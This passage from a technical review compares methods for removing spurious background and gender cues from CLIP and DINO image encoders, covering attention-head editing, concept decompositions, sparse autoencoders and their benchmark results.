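RoboShot (Adila et al., 2023) edits the image vector. A language model lists harmful concepts, such as types of background, and helpful ones, such as features of the bird. RoboShot projects out the harmful directions and amplifies the helpful ones. Ortho-Cali (Chuang et al., 2023) edits the text vectors instead. The user has to name the cue, in this case the background, because the method takes pairs of prompts that name the same bird on different backgrounds. It then computes a projection that brings the two vectors of each pair closer together.

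The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Hand-labelled removal | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| RoboShot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, removal only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
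| Both edits on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Removing the heads the search found worked about as well as removing hand-labelled heads in ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, but scored ten points lower in ViT-L/14. Removing only one head from ViT-L/14 probably left other background heads in place.

Strengthening alone beat removal alone in every model, and adding removal to strengthening gained only 1.7 points in ViT-L/14. Hand-labelled removal had no strengthening step, so the full method's advantage over it is weak evidence about which heads are best to remove. Comparing the full method with hand-labelled removal plus strengthening would be informative, but the paper doesn't do this.

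The Locate-Then-Correct abstract claims a gain in worst-group accuracy of more than 50% over methods that need no training. The gain over plain CLIP is 68% for ViT-L/14 and somewhat under 50% for the other two models. The gain over the best competing method for each model is 8%, 2% and 17%. In ViT-L/14, Ortho-Cali came within 1.3 points of Locate-Then-Correct's worst-group accuracy without changing the image side, although its average accuracy was lower (78.6% against 84.1%). In ViT-H/14, Ortho-Cali fell far below plain CLIP. Locate-Then-Correct's clearest advantage is that it worked in all three models.

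Editing random heads made every model worse, but random removals had helped two of the three models in 2023. The strengthening step may explain the difference, because doubling the output of a random head can amplify the background. This random-head control supports the choice of heads for the combined edit, but it doesn't test removal separately.

Training a small classifier on CLIP's vectors can raise worst-group accuracy further, if the training takes the groups into account. With ordinary training, the classifier scored 35.2% in ViT-B/16, below plain CLIP. Yeo and colleagues used a version of JTT ("just train twice") that gives the mismatched training images about a hundred times their normal weight. This reached 72.3%, 81.6% and 85.7% in the three models. Applying Locate-Then-Correct to the image vectors after this training raised the scores to 86.4%, 89.6% and 89.1%.

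### Why hand-labelled removal scored 61.8% instead of 72.9%

Gandelsman and colleagues had reported 72.9% for ViT-L/14 after removing the location heads. (The matching 72.9% in the table above is a coincidence.) Yeo and colleagues got 61.8% with what should be the same procedure, and they don't explain the 11.1-point difference.

Plain CLIP accounts for 3.2 of these points, since it scored 47.7% in 2023 and 44.5% in 2025. The remaining 7.9 come from a smaller gain, 17.3 points instead of 25.2. The other two models had similar gains in both studies (11.9 and 12.6 points for ViT-B/16, 6.1 and 8.4 for ViT-H/14). The edit to ViT-L/14 therefore probably differed between the studies, most likely in the choice of heads. Several heads in ViT-L/14 are borderline, and neither paper lists the heads that it removed. Yeo and colleagues warn that people may disagree about the labels.

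The wording of the class descriptions may also matter. Plain ViT-H/14 had a worst-group accuracy of 37.2% in the 2023 study and 50.3% in the 2025 study, while its average accuracy fell from 77.0% to 69.5%. This pattern suggests that the balance between "landbird" and "waterbird" answers had shifted, which a different prompt can cause. The shift changed worst-group accuracy by 13 points with no heads removed, which is more than removing the location heads changed it in either study.

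### CounterAnimal: ordinary photographs and many classes

Waterbirds has only two classes, and its photographs are composites. CounterAnimal, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from ImageNet. The easy set shows each animal in common surroundings, such as snow for a polar bear, and the hard set shows it in unusual ones, such as grass. In Yeo and colleagues' test, CLIP had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 5,926 hard images.

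| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Hand-labelled removal | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| RoboShot | 53.5 | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| Ortho-Cali | 52.9 | 60.0 | 70.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

Removing the hand-labelled heads lowered accuracy in all three models, even though the background should mislead CLIP most on these images. With 1,000 classes, the surroundings are often useful even when they are unusual for the animal. Grass makes a polar bear less likely, but it also rules out sharks and starfish. The location heads may also carry information about the animals themselves, which matters more when CLIP has to tell a polar bear from an arctic fox than when it sorts birds into two groups.

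Locate-Then-Correct was the only method that didn't lower accuracy, but it raised ViT-L/14's accuracy by just 0.2 points, or about 12 photographs. Part of the problem is that strengthening needs a pair of classes to contrast. Yeo and colleagues paired each animal with the class CLIP most often confused it with on the easy set, then used CLIP's first guess for a photograph to choose the pair. If CLIP guessed "seal" for a polar bear, the method could strengthen features unrelated to the actual confusion. The researchers also removed the same heads they had found on Waterbirds instead of searching again.

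They also report the gap in accuracy between easy and hard images, but they almost certainly measured it against plain CLIP's accuracy on the easy images for every method. For each model, the accuracy on hard images and the gap add up to practically the same total with every method (81.9 for ViT-L/14). The gaps therefore add no information beyond the accuracy on hard images, even though hand-labelled removal appears to widen the gap for ViT-L/14 from 15.8 to 19.4 points. How the edits affect accuracy on animals in their usual surroundings remains unknown.

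### Gender and occupation

Yeo and colleagues also used GenderBias-VL, a set of generated images of men and women in 177 occupations. CLIP has to choose between the correct occupation and one stereotypically associated with the other gender, for example "pilot" and "flight attendant". The measure of bias is the difference between CLIP's accuracy on men and on women. Plain CLIP recognised legal secretaries of both genders well but was much better at recognising male lawyers than female ones.

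They used 25 occupations to find the heads and tested on the other 152. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for the ten occupations where plain CLIP had the largest gaps.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Hand-labelled removal | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Ortho-Cali | 36.2 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, removal only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
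| Locate-Then-Correct, both | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both edits on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

When the edit only removed heads, the search and the hand labels again led to similar results. Editing random heads reduced the gap more than removing the gender heads did, partly because the ten occupations were selected for having the most extreme gaps in plain CLIP. Almost any change to the model will tend to make those gaps less extreme. Across all test occupations, the random edit left the average gap nearly unchanged in ViT-H/14 (15.2 to 15.0) and increased it in ViT-L/14 (12.9 to 14.6). Locate-Then-Correct lowered it in every model, to between 9.4 and 10.1, so the selection alone does not explain its effect. Ortho-Cali did slightly better on this measure in the two larger models.

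A gap can also shrink because the model loses information, as can the skew in the portrait test. The results for the edited models include gaps but not accuracies, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model getting worse at recognising the occupation.

RoboShot increased the average gap in all three models. Yeo and colleagues suspect that safeguards kept RoboShot's language model from naming gender as a misleading cue. A method that relies on a language model to name misleading cues may therefore fail on the ones people most want to remove.

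In a second test, they removed the gender heads found on GenderBias-VL from CLIP, then searched 10,954 portraits for "a photo of an evil person" and nine similar descriptions. MaxSkew, the measure of overrepresentation that Madasu and colleagues used for occupations, fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16, from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14, and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H/14. Removing the heads therefore had some effect even on a different kind of image from the one used to find them. Removing hand-labelled heads gave identical scores in the two smaller models, so the automatic method probably found the same heads a person would choose.

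*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) describes a related method for reducing demographic bias. The method uses labelled images to identify the heads that encode demographic information. It then either zeroes their outputs at the class token or replaces them with a prototype, a standard output for a demographic group.

### Heads that encode the background and heads that link it to a class

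In Waterbirds, the heads that caused errors were not the ones that best distinguished land from water. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the search with CLIP naming the background instead of the bird, they found different heads.

| Model | Best at naming the background | Selected for removal by the bird search |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | L11.H6: the Namib Desert, Monaco, the Florida Everglades | L10.H10: boating on a lake, farmland, a garden pond |
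| ViT-L/14 | L22.H2: park greenery, a home interior, a subway station | L23.H14: dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, boats |

Judging by TextSpan's texts, L22.H2 is the head that most clearly responds to types of place, so anyone labelling heads by hand would pick it. Few would pick L23.H14, whose texts are mostly about animals and vehicles.

Removing the heads in the middle column made CLIP much worse at naming the background. Removing those in the right-hand column had a smaller effect, and CLIP remained fairly good at naming bird and background together, as in "a photo of a landbird on ocean". Yeo and colleagues conclude that the heads in the right-hand column encode the association between background and class, rather than the bird or the background itself. To check this, they had a language model write captions for the images and estimated how much each word in a caption contributed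 to its match with a head's output. For L23.H14, the most important words included some related to birds ("beak", "warbler", "gull") and some related to landscapes ("bamboo", "lake", "forest").

If the conclusion is right, one could stop CLIP from using water as evidence for a waterbird while keeping its ability to recognise water, which a search engine needs. But the evidence has other possible explanations. A head that carries a little information about both birds and backgrounds would produce the same mixed list of words, and removing one head may have little effect on naming the background because other heads carry the same information. On Waterbirds, removing the association head L23.H14 from ViT-L/14 also raised worst-group accuracy less than removing the hand-labelled background heads did, to 51.8% compared with 61.8%.

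Part of the association may lie outside the image encoder. The background's contribution to the margin is

c_background · (t_landbird − t_waterbird),

so a head that writes "water" into the image vector favours "waterbird" only as far as the text vector for "waterbird" itself points towards water. Given the name, it probably does. This would explain how Ortho-Cali could raise worst-group accuracy in ViT-L/14 from 44.5% to 73.3% by changing only the text vectors. For gender, the search for the cue and the search for the association found the same heads.

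### Removing word concepts with SpLiCE

Attention heads are convenient to edit because they are already separate parts of the network, but a head may contain several concepts or only part of one. Other methods instead divide the encoder's final image vector into concepts.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write each image vector as a sum of text vectors. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, after removing near-duplicates and offensive material. To deal with the different regions that image and text vectors occupy, they first subtract the average from each. For an image vector z and a matrix C of concept vectors, they look for the weights w that minimise

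‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σᵢ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term keeps the sum close to the original vector. The second penalises every weight, so most become zero. A larger λ leaves fewer concepts, typically 5 to 20 per image. Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

To remove a concept, one sets its weight to zero and adds up the rest. Bhalla and colleagues did this with "glasses" and "eyewear" on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. With a ViT-B/32, zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% to 69% for recognising glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for gender. The edit was less selective with a trained linear probe, whose accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. These tests show that removing a concept can make its information harder to read, but not that it corrects errors. Bhalla and colleagues also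 removed background concepts from Waterbirds images in a similar experiment.

The decomposition needs no labels, but a person has to choose which words to remove. SpLiCE can help by revealing cues that nobody suspected. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues checked the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. TextSpan describes a model's heads, not individual classes, so it would not have revealed this pattern.

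The main drawback is that the rebuilt vector differs from the original. At 20 to 35 concepts per image, accuracy on two object datasets fell from 90% to 86% (Caltech101) and from 92% to 83% (VOC 2007). Animal species are a particular problem because one or two common words can't describe a "red-breasted merganser". On Waterbirds, the decomposition might therefore lose details of the bird along with the background. Because rebuilding the vector changes it, the effect of removing a concept should be measured against the rebuilt vector with all its concepts, as in the figures for glasses above.

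### Removing statistically found concepts

A fixed vocabulary can't represent a concept for which it has no word. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, instead derive the concepts from the image vectors. They stack the vectors into a matrix A and use the singular value decomposition to find the k directions that capture the most variation:

A ≈ U D Vᵀ.

These directions often mix unrelated things; one combined screws with knitwear. But for any rotation R, the concepts VR with the weights UDR rebuild the matrix equally well, because the rotation cancels out. Zhao and colleagues use Varimax to choose the rotation that pushes each image's weights towards either large values or zero. Each image then depends on few concepts, and each concept tends to cover images of one kind.

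They also test whether the vectors have any preferred directions. If they don't, randomly rotating each image's weights should not change statistics that measure how uneven the weights are. The real values were far outside the range that random rotation produced for ImageNet photographs, but well inside it for images of pure noise, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.81. This supports the claim that CLIP's vectors contain real structure, but doesn't establish that each concept corresponds to something a person would recognise.

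For Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues divided the vectors of a ViT-B/32 into 50 concepts. To find the background concepts, they wrote descriptions of the form "A {bird type} with a {background type} background". They removed a concept if the descriptions that best matched it shared a background but named different birds. The procedure needs no labels for individual images, but someone has to know that the background is the problem.

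The table gives their results in percent. iWildCam contains camera-trap pictures of animals, and the misleading cue is the camera's location. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the misleading cue was glasses.

| Vectors | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | iWildCam, accuracy | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1 | 84.8 | 6.2 | 74.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 39.0 | 85.5 | 3.8 | 74.9 |
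| Rebuilt without the cue | 60.7 | 89.6 | 18.8 | 75.1 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 points. Rebuilding the vectors contributed only 0.9 points, so the rest came from removing the background concepts. Zhao and colleagues didn't remove random concepts for comparison, and they set the weights to zero instead of to their average. Some of the gain could therefore come from a shift towards one class, as with removing random heads.

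The iWildCam result is weaker than the tripled accuracy suggests, because the average accuracy per species was only 0.6%. With 182 classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 1/182, or 0.55%, on this measure, so the edited model may just have given a common answer more often. On CelebA, most of the small gain in worst-group accuracy came from rebuilding the vectors, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened from 7.0 to 7.5 points.

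### Removing features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder combines aspects of both methods. It learns its directions from images, so it doesn't need a vocabulary and can be trained on encoders without a text side, such as DINO. It also learns enough directions to have separate features for ponds, beaches and bamboo, which a set of 50 concepts might have to combine.

Suppose a feature with direction d has activation w for an image. One can remove it by subtracting its contribution from the original vector:

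v′ = v − w d.

This avoids the main drawback of rebuilding the vector, because whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in place. Choosing the features is the hard part, since judging thousands of them by eye takes far longer than labelling 64 heads. With group labels, one could instead compare wrong and correct answers on mismatched images, as Locate-Then-Correct does for heads. Dividing the vector more finely also makes it easier to miss part of what should be removed. If the background is spread over thirty features and the edit removes ten, the other twenty can still cause classification errors.

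### Why the gains can't be ranked

The table collects the main results. The figures are worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, except for SpLiCE.

| What the edit changes | What the user supplies | Model | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads labelled by hand | A reading of the TextSpan lists | ViT-L/14 | 44.5 → 61.8 |
| Heads found by Locate-Then-Correct, with strengthening | Bird and background labels for a sample; descriptions from a language model | ViT-L/14 | 44.5 → 74.6 |
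| Text vectors (Ortho-Cali) | The names of the classes and the cue; a validation set | ViT-L/14 | 44.5 → 73.3 |
| Weights on words (SpLiCE) | The words to remove | ViT-B/32 | Glasses 88 → 69, gender 97 → 96 |
| 50 statistically found concepts | Descriptions that name birds and backgrounds | ViT-B/32 | 38.1 → 60.7 |

The ViT-L/14 rows come from one study and can be compared, though with some caution because Yeo and colleagues implemented the competing methods themselves. The result from Zhao and colleagues isn't comparable with these rows. They used a smaller model, the prompts "a landbird" and "a waterbird" without "A photo of", and a set of 4,795 images, which is the size of the skewed training set. Yeo and colleagues tested on 5,794 images. The skew also explains why plain CLIP's average is 84.8% in one study and around 72% in the other. A gain of 22.6 points from 38.1% can't be ranked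 against a gain of 17.3 points from 44.5%, because a model that makes more errors due to the background has more to gain from removing its influence.

Such differences can be large. Two research teams applied the same hand-labelled removal procedure to the same type of model and the same dataset, and their results differed by 11 points, which is more than the difference between several of the methods. A useful comparison would give every method the same image vectors, prompts and labels. It would also report results for all four groups and include random edits of the same size for each unit.

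## Analysing DINO and other encoders that have no text encoder

TextSpan relies on the embedding space that CLIP's images and texts share, and DINO has no such space. One can still split DINO's class token into the contributions of each head and MLP, but these are unlabelled vectors, with nothing to show which ones concern the background.

An image encoder that has no text encoder can be analysed by translating the pieces of its representation into CLIP's space and labelling them there. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) developed this translation in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* and used it to remove background information from DINO on Waterbirds. DINO can also be studied directly, for example through its attention maps, its patch tokens and the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in them.

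### RepDecompose: splitting the vector automatically

The formulas for CLIP apply to a plain vision transformer. Other designs need different ones. Swin, for example, limits attention to windows of neighbouring patches and merges patches between layers, while MaxViT mixes attention with convolutions. RepDecompose avoids deriving new formulas for each design by working backwards through the computational graph, the record of operations that the software keeps while it computes the image vector:

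1. Start from the final vector and look at the operation that produced it.
2. If the operation is linear, such as an addition or a matrix multiplication, apply it to each term of its input separately. The terms still add up to the same vector.
3. Where the operation sums over heads or tokens, keep the summands as separate terms.
4. At a nonlinear operation, stop and treat its output as a single term.

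The search also stops at the input of every head and MLP, so it returns only direct effects. It could in principle follow one component's contribution through another, but Balasubramanian and colleagues left that for later work. The search handles layer normalisation as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP.

They applied it to the ViT-B versions of DINO, DINOv2 and DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. In each model, they split the last five attention layers into their 60 heads, treated each of the last five MLPs as a separate term, and combined everything earlier into one term.

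### CompAlign: mapping each component into CLIP's space

CompAlign learns a separate linear map fᵢ for each component's contribution cᵢ. It trains the maps so that the translated contributions add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the same image:

loss = average of [1 − cos(Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP)] + λ Σᵢ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖.

The first term is the average cosine distance between the translated vector and CLIP's vector. The second, weighted by λ = 1/768, penalises maps that aren't orthogonal. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Training needs only images, and Balasubramanian and colleagues made at most one pass over ImageNet's validation images.

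The penalty prevents the translation from changing a component's role. Suppose a head's outputs vary by 3 along a direction for colour and by 0.3 along a direction for texture. An unrestricted map could stretch texture twentyfold if that brought the total closer to CLIP's vector, and TextSpan would then describe a colour head as a texture head. A rotation would leave the variation at 3 and 0.3.

Balasubramanian and colleagues derive orthogonality from two requirements. If one vector is at most as long as another, its translation must also be at most as long, first when the same map translates both vectors and second when different maps do. The first requirement implies that vectors of equal length have translations of equal length, so each map multiplies all lengths by one factor. The second makes that factor the same for every component. The loss sets the factor to 1, which does not affect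 cosine similarity because cosine similarity ignores the length of the total.

Even so, the first term of the loss constrains only the sum of the mapped components. A map can still turn one component's colour direction towards texture if the other components compensate. Also, because the target is CLIP's vector, anything that DINO encodes but CLIP doesn't has no correct direction in CLIP's space.

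### What a match rate of 18.5% means

The labels can be checked for DeiT because its ImageNet classifier has a vector in DeiT's own space for each of the 1,000 classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan with these vectors to get ten reference classes per component. They then translated the components into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's text vectors for the same 1,000 classes, and counted how many of the ten reference classes reappeared.

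| Method | Exact matches | Cosine distance to CLIP's vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 8% | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty (CompAlign) | 18.5% | 0.17 |

Two random lists of ten classes out of 1,000 would overlap by 1% on average, so the translation preserves some information. Separate maps account for most of the improvement over a single map, and the orthogonality penalty adds three points. Still, fewer than two labels in ten match. One component's reference list contains a wardrobe, a medicine cabinet, a desk, a refrigerator, a bathtub and other furnishings. CompAlign's list for it has a bathtub, a dining table, a shoji screen and a filing cabinet, but also a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and gyromitra, a mushroom. A reader who had seen the reference list could recognise the indoor theme in CompAlign's list,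 but might well miss it otherwise.

The figure is somewhat strict, since it counts a filing cabinet in place of a medicine cabinet as a failure. A different choice early in TextSpan's search can also change the rest of the list. But the test covers only DeiT, so the labels for DINO could be better or worse. It would be unwise to infer what a single DINO head does from its translated list, although one might do so for the clearest heads in CLIP.

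### Scoring components for a feature

Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore don't give each component a name. They compute a score for every pair of a component and a feature, such as "location" or "colour":

1. Describe the feature by examples. For location these are "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh".
2. Encode the examples with CLIP's text encoder and replace the vectors with orthogonal directions b that span the same space.
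3. For each direction, compute the correlation across images between the component's translated contribution and the whole translated vector, both projected onto b.
4. Average the correlations.

A component scores near 1 for location if its output rises and falls with the whole vector's information about places. Often, the same component scored high for several features, and many components scored high for the same feature. In Swin and MaxViT, individual components responded only weakly to any one feature, but several together could encode it well.

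To test the scores, the researchers also ranked the components by how closely their similarity to a text tracked that of CLIP's own image vector. For location, the rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking by score was 0.83 for DINO and 0.86 for DINOv2. For shape, it was 0.71 for DINO and 0.51 for DINOv2. Both rankings use the translated contributions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the translation is accurate. The score is also based on correlation, which doesn't depend on the size of a contribution, so a head that adds a tiny amount of location information in the right images can outrank one that adds a large amount less consistently.

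Image search provides evidence that depends less on CLIP. For a given feature, Balasubramanian and colleagues selected the components whose score for it most exceeded their scores for all other features. They then compared images by these components' untranslated outputs. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards, while the "fabric" components retrieved bags made of similar glossy material. CLIP helped to choose the components but not to compare the images, so the specialisation must exist in the encoder. But they tuned the number of components for each query image, so the examples probably look better than typical results.

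### Which layers matter

To test whether the last few layers matter as much in other encoders as in CLIP, Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated the layers of six encoders cumulatively, starting from the last, and measured accuracy on ImageNet. In CLIP and DINOv2, ablating the last few layers reduced accuracy to zero. In DINO, DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were ablated. Ablating the last four layers of MaxViT barely reduced its accuracy.

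The slow group consists of the encoders trained on ImageNet, with or without labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that such models store features useful for ImageNet redundantly across layers. The contrast between DINO and DINOv2 supports this, because they were trained with related methods on different data. But only two of the six encoders were trained on other images, and both had far more training images, so the amount of data could be the cause instead.

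Deleting one or two heads from DINO to remove a cue may change little, because other layers supply the same information.

### Removing location components on Waterbirds

For each encoder, Balasubramanian and colleagues selected the ten components most associated with "location" but not with "bird", and replaced their contributions with the average over Waterbirds. They first rebuilt the dataset without background photographs that already contained birds, so the results aren't directly comparable with those on the original version. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the replacement.

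| Group | DINO | DINOv2 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.2 → 95.6 | 100.0 → 99.7 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
| Landbird on water | 83.2 → 94.3 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 53.4 → 74.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 98.5 → 94.4 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 92.0 → 81.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 80.0 → 91.1 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 50.7 → 74.6 |
| Worst group | 80.0 → 91.1 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 50.7 → 74.4 |

Worst-group accuracy also rose in DeiT (73.3 to 81.5), Swin (83.4 to 87.1) and MaxViT (77.7 to 81.4).

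In DINO, accuracy rose by 11 points in both mismatched groups and fell by a few points in both matched groups, as one would expect if the model relied less on the background. DINO's accuracy on landbirds had been 15.0 points higher on land than on water, and the removal reduced this difference to 1.3 points. For waterbirds, the difference between backgrounds fell from 18.5 points to 3.3. Removing ten of the 65 components was therefore enough to eliminate most of the effect, despite the redundancy.

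CLIP's worst group gained 23.7 points, about twice the gain from hand-labelled removal in a model of the same size in 2023, but its matched groups lost 9 to 11 points. If the four groups were in the same proportions as in the Waterbirds training set, CLIP's average accuracy would fall from about 92% to 84%, and DINO's from about 97.5% to 95.3%. DINOv2 made so few errors that there was little to correct. Removing whole components may be safer than deleting entries of DINOv2's vector, which made its results worse when Darbinyan and colleagues tried it, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

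Balasubramanian and colleagues don't state which classifier they used to classify the birds with DINO. They probably trained a linear classifier on each encoder's vectors and called the correction "zero-shot" because they didn't retrain the classifier after the removal. "Zero-shot" could also mean that they compared the translated vectors with CLIP's text vectors, but the accuracies make this unlikely. The translation imitates CLIP's vector, so this method should produce errors similar to CLIP's, yet the intact DINOv2 scored 96.7% in its worst group and CLIP scored 50.7%.

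If so, the table doesn't show that DINO relies less on backgrounds than CLIP does. A trained classifier can learn to ignore or exploit the background, depending on its training images, whereas text descriptions can't adapt to the dataset. The experiment also lacks error bars and a comparison with random removals, which accounted for part of the gain in CLIP.

With a trained linear classifier, one could choose the components without CLIP. The classifier has a weight vector for each class, so a component's share of the margin between the two classes is the dot product of its contribution with the difference between their weight vectors. Comparing these shares between mismatched images that the model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, as Locate-Then-Correct does, would identify harmful components. This would require bird and background labels, but no text descriptions of the components.

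### Attention maps, artefact tokens and registers

DINO's attention maps outline objects using only the attention weights, whereas heatmaps made from translated contributions also reflect the information that the heads copy. For DINO, these heatmaps scored 48.6% mIoU against the true object regions in ImageNet photographs, compared with 45.4% for the better of two existing methods.

Attention maps of larger encoders often contain bright spots on patches unrelated to the image's subject. The tokens at these positions, which researchers call artefacts, have unusually large norms (lengths). *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* compares average attention maps over ImageNet's validation images and finds artefacts in DINOv2, in CLIP and in DeiT III, which was trained on labelled images. A heatmap of such a model may make it look as if a patch of empty sky decided the classification.

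The remedy is to add register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that, like the class token, belong to no patch. Unlike the class token, they aren't used in the output. DINOv2 trained with registers has much cleaner maps, probably because the network has to store information about the whole image somewhere and uses patch tokens when it has no registers. Studies of what the registers contain, described below, fit this explanation.

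Even clean attention maps can be hard to tell apart. In DINOv2, most heads attend mainly to the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the subject. In a picture of doughnuts in front of a box, every head attended at least partly to the box. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* therefore changes the training so that the method picks a random box in an image, finds the heads that attend most to it, and switches off the others in the last layer. It then trains the student's output to match the teacher's output for the cropped box alone. A second loss instead uses the heads that attend outside the box and an image with the box masked.

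With both losses, different heads of a ViT-L came to attend to different parts of the image. Masks made from the average attention map improved from 63.7% to 67.3% mIoU on ImageNet, while either loss alone made almost no difference. Nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.7% to 80.3%.

This specialisation comes from the added losses, so it isn't a property of DINOv2 as Meta released it. The heads also specialise by position, so one that attends to the upper left copies sky from one photograph and a bird from the next, and removing it would not remove the background. The paper suggests that users could switch off such heads to change what a model attends to, but doesn't test this.

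### Dictionaries of DINOv2's concepts

A sparse autoencoder can split DINO's token representations into finer parts than attention heads do. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest published dictionary for DINOv2, with 32,000 directions. It studies a ViT-B with four registers, which turns an image into 261 tokens (256 patch tokens, a class token and the registers). The autoencoder approximates each token as a sum of about eight directions, and these sums capture more than 88% of the variance.

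Ordinary sparse autoencoders often find different directions in each training run. Fel and colleagues avoided this by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real tokens, which they summarised as 128,000 cluster centres. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) had earlier used this approach to build a dictionary of 16,000 directions for DINOv2. The dictionary's concepts include parts of animal faces, such as ears and cheeks, and an "under" group that responds to the lower side of birds, zebras and aeroplanes.

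To find out which concepts a task uses, Fel and colleagues trained linear probes. If Z holds the concepts' activations, D their directions and W a probe's weights, the prediction is approximately

Z D Wᵀ = Z (D Wᵀ),

so D Wᵀ gives each concept's weight for each class. Multiplying this weight by the concept's average activation gives its importance. Recognising ImageNet's classes drew on many concepts, while outlining objects and estimating depth each used a smaller set. The 50 most important concepts for outlining all responded to the edges of objects.

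Fel and colleagues found that a concept they call "Elsewhere" was among the top three for rabbits, foxes, cats and several other classes. It is active on most of the image except the animal, but it disappeared when they masked the animal. It therefore seems to indicate that the animal is somewhere else in the image, rather than just that a patch is background.

Someone trying to remove spurious correlations who saw the heatmap of an "Elsewhere" concept would conclude that the classifier relies on grass, and might delete the concept as a misleading cue, which would remove evidence about the rabbit. Changing the image is a safer test than relying on the heatmap. The same is true for CLIP's head heatmaps, which can be misleading in the other direction.

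Hundreds of concepts in the dictionary are active only on register tokens, and they respond to properties of the whole picture such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. Searching only the patch tokens for misleading cues would therefore miss, for instance, a link between a class and a type of lighting. Only one concept is exclusive to the class token, and it is active for every image.

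Some features of the dictionary complicate editing. Some pairs of concepts, such as white shirts and black shirts, point in nearly opposite directions. Projecting out the direction removes both concepts, while subtracting the active concept's contribution removes only that one. The directions are also more similar to one another than they would be if the network kept its concepts as separate as possible. Fel and colleagues hypothesise that a token may be better understood as a sum of mixtures, for example a mixture of animals plus a mixture of colours, in which each concept is a region around a typical example. This fits how attention works, because each head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds up the heads. If they are right, subtracting a large amount of one direction could produce a token unlike any the network normally generates.

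### Whether the concepts are readable

High reconstruction accuracy doesn't show that people can understand the directions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested this on autoencoders for DINOv2 and two other encoders. Its method also describes concepts in words without using CLIP's joint space. A captioning model describes each region of an image. A language model receives the captions from five images that strongly activate a concept, along with the activation in each region, and writes an explanation of the concept. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the activations in ten new images, five that strongly activate the concept and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a vague or wrong explanation scores low.

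Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score in a user study and compared it with six common measures, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the similarity between directions. The measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another, so we cannot infer from the 88% that Fel and colleagues report how many of the 32,000 concepts a person could name. The new score can also mislead, because a concept that captions rarely mention, such as motion blur, will look uninterpretable.

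Another check is to compare feature dictionaries across models. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trains autoencoders on DINOv2 and DINOv3 and matches each DINOv2 feature to its closest DINOv3 counterpart. Since the newer model refines the older one, a feature without a good match may be an accident of the autoencoder's training. A good match makes a feature more credible but doesn't establish what it represents.

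### Must a vision transformer be readable patch by patch?

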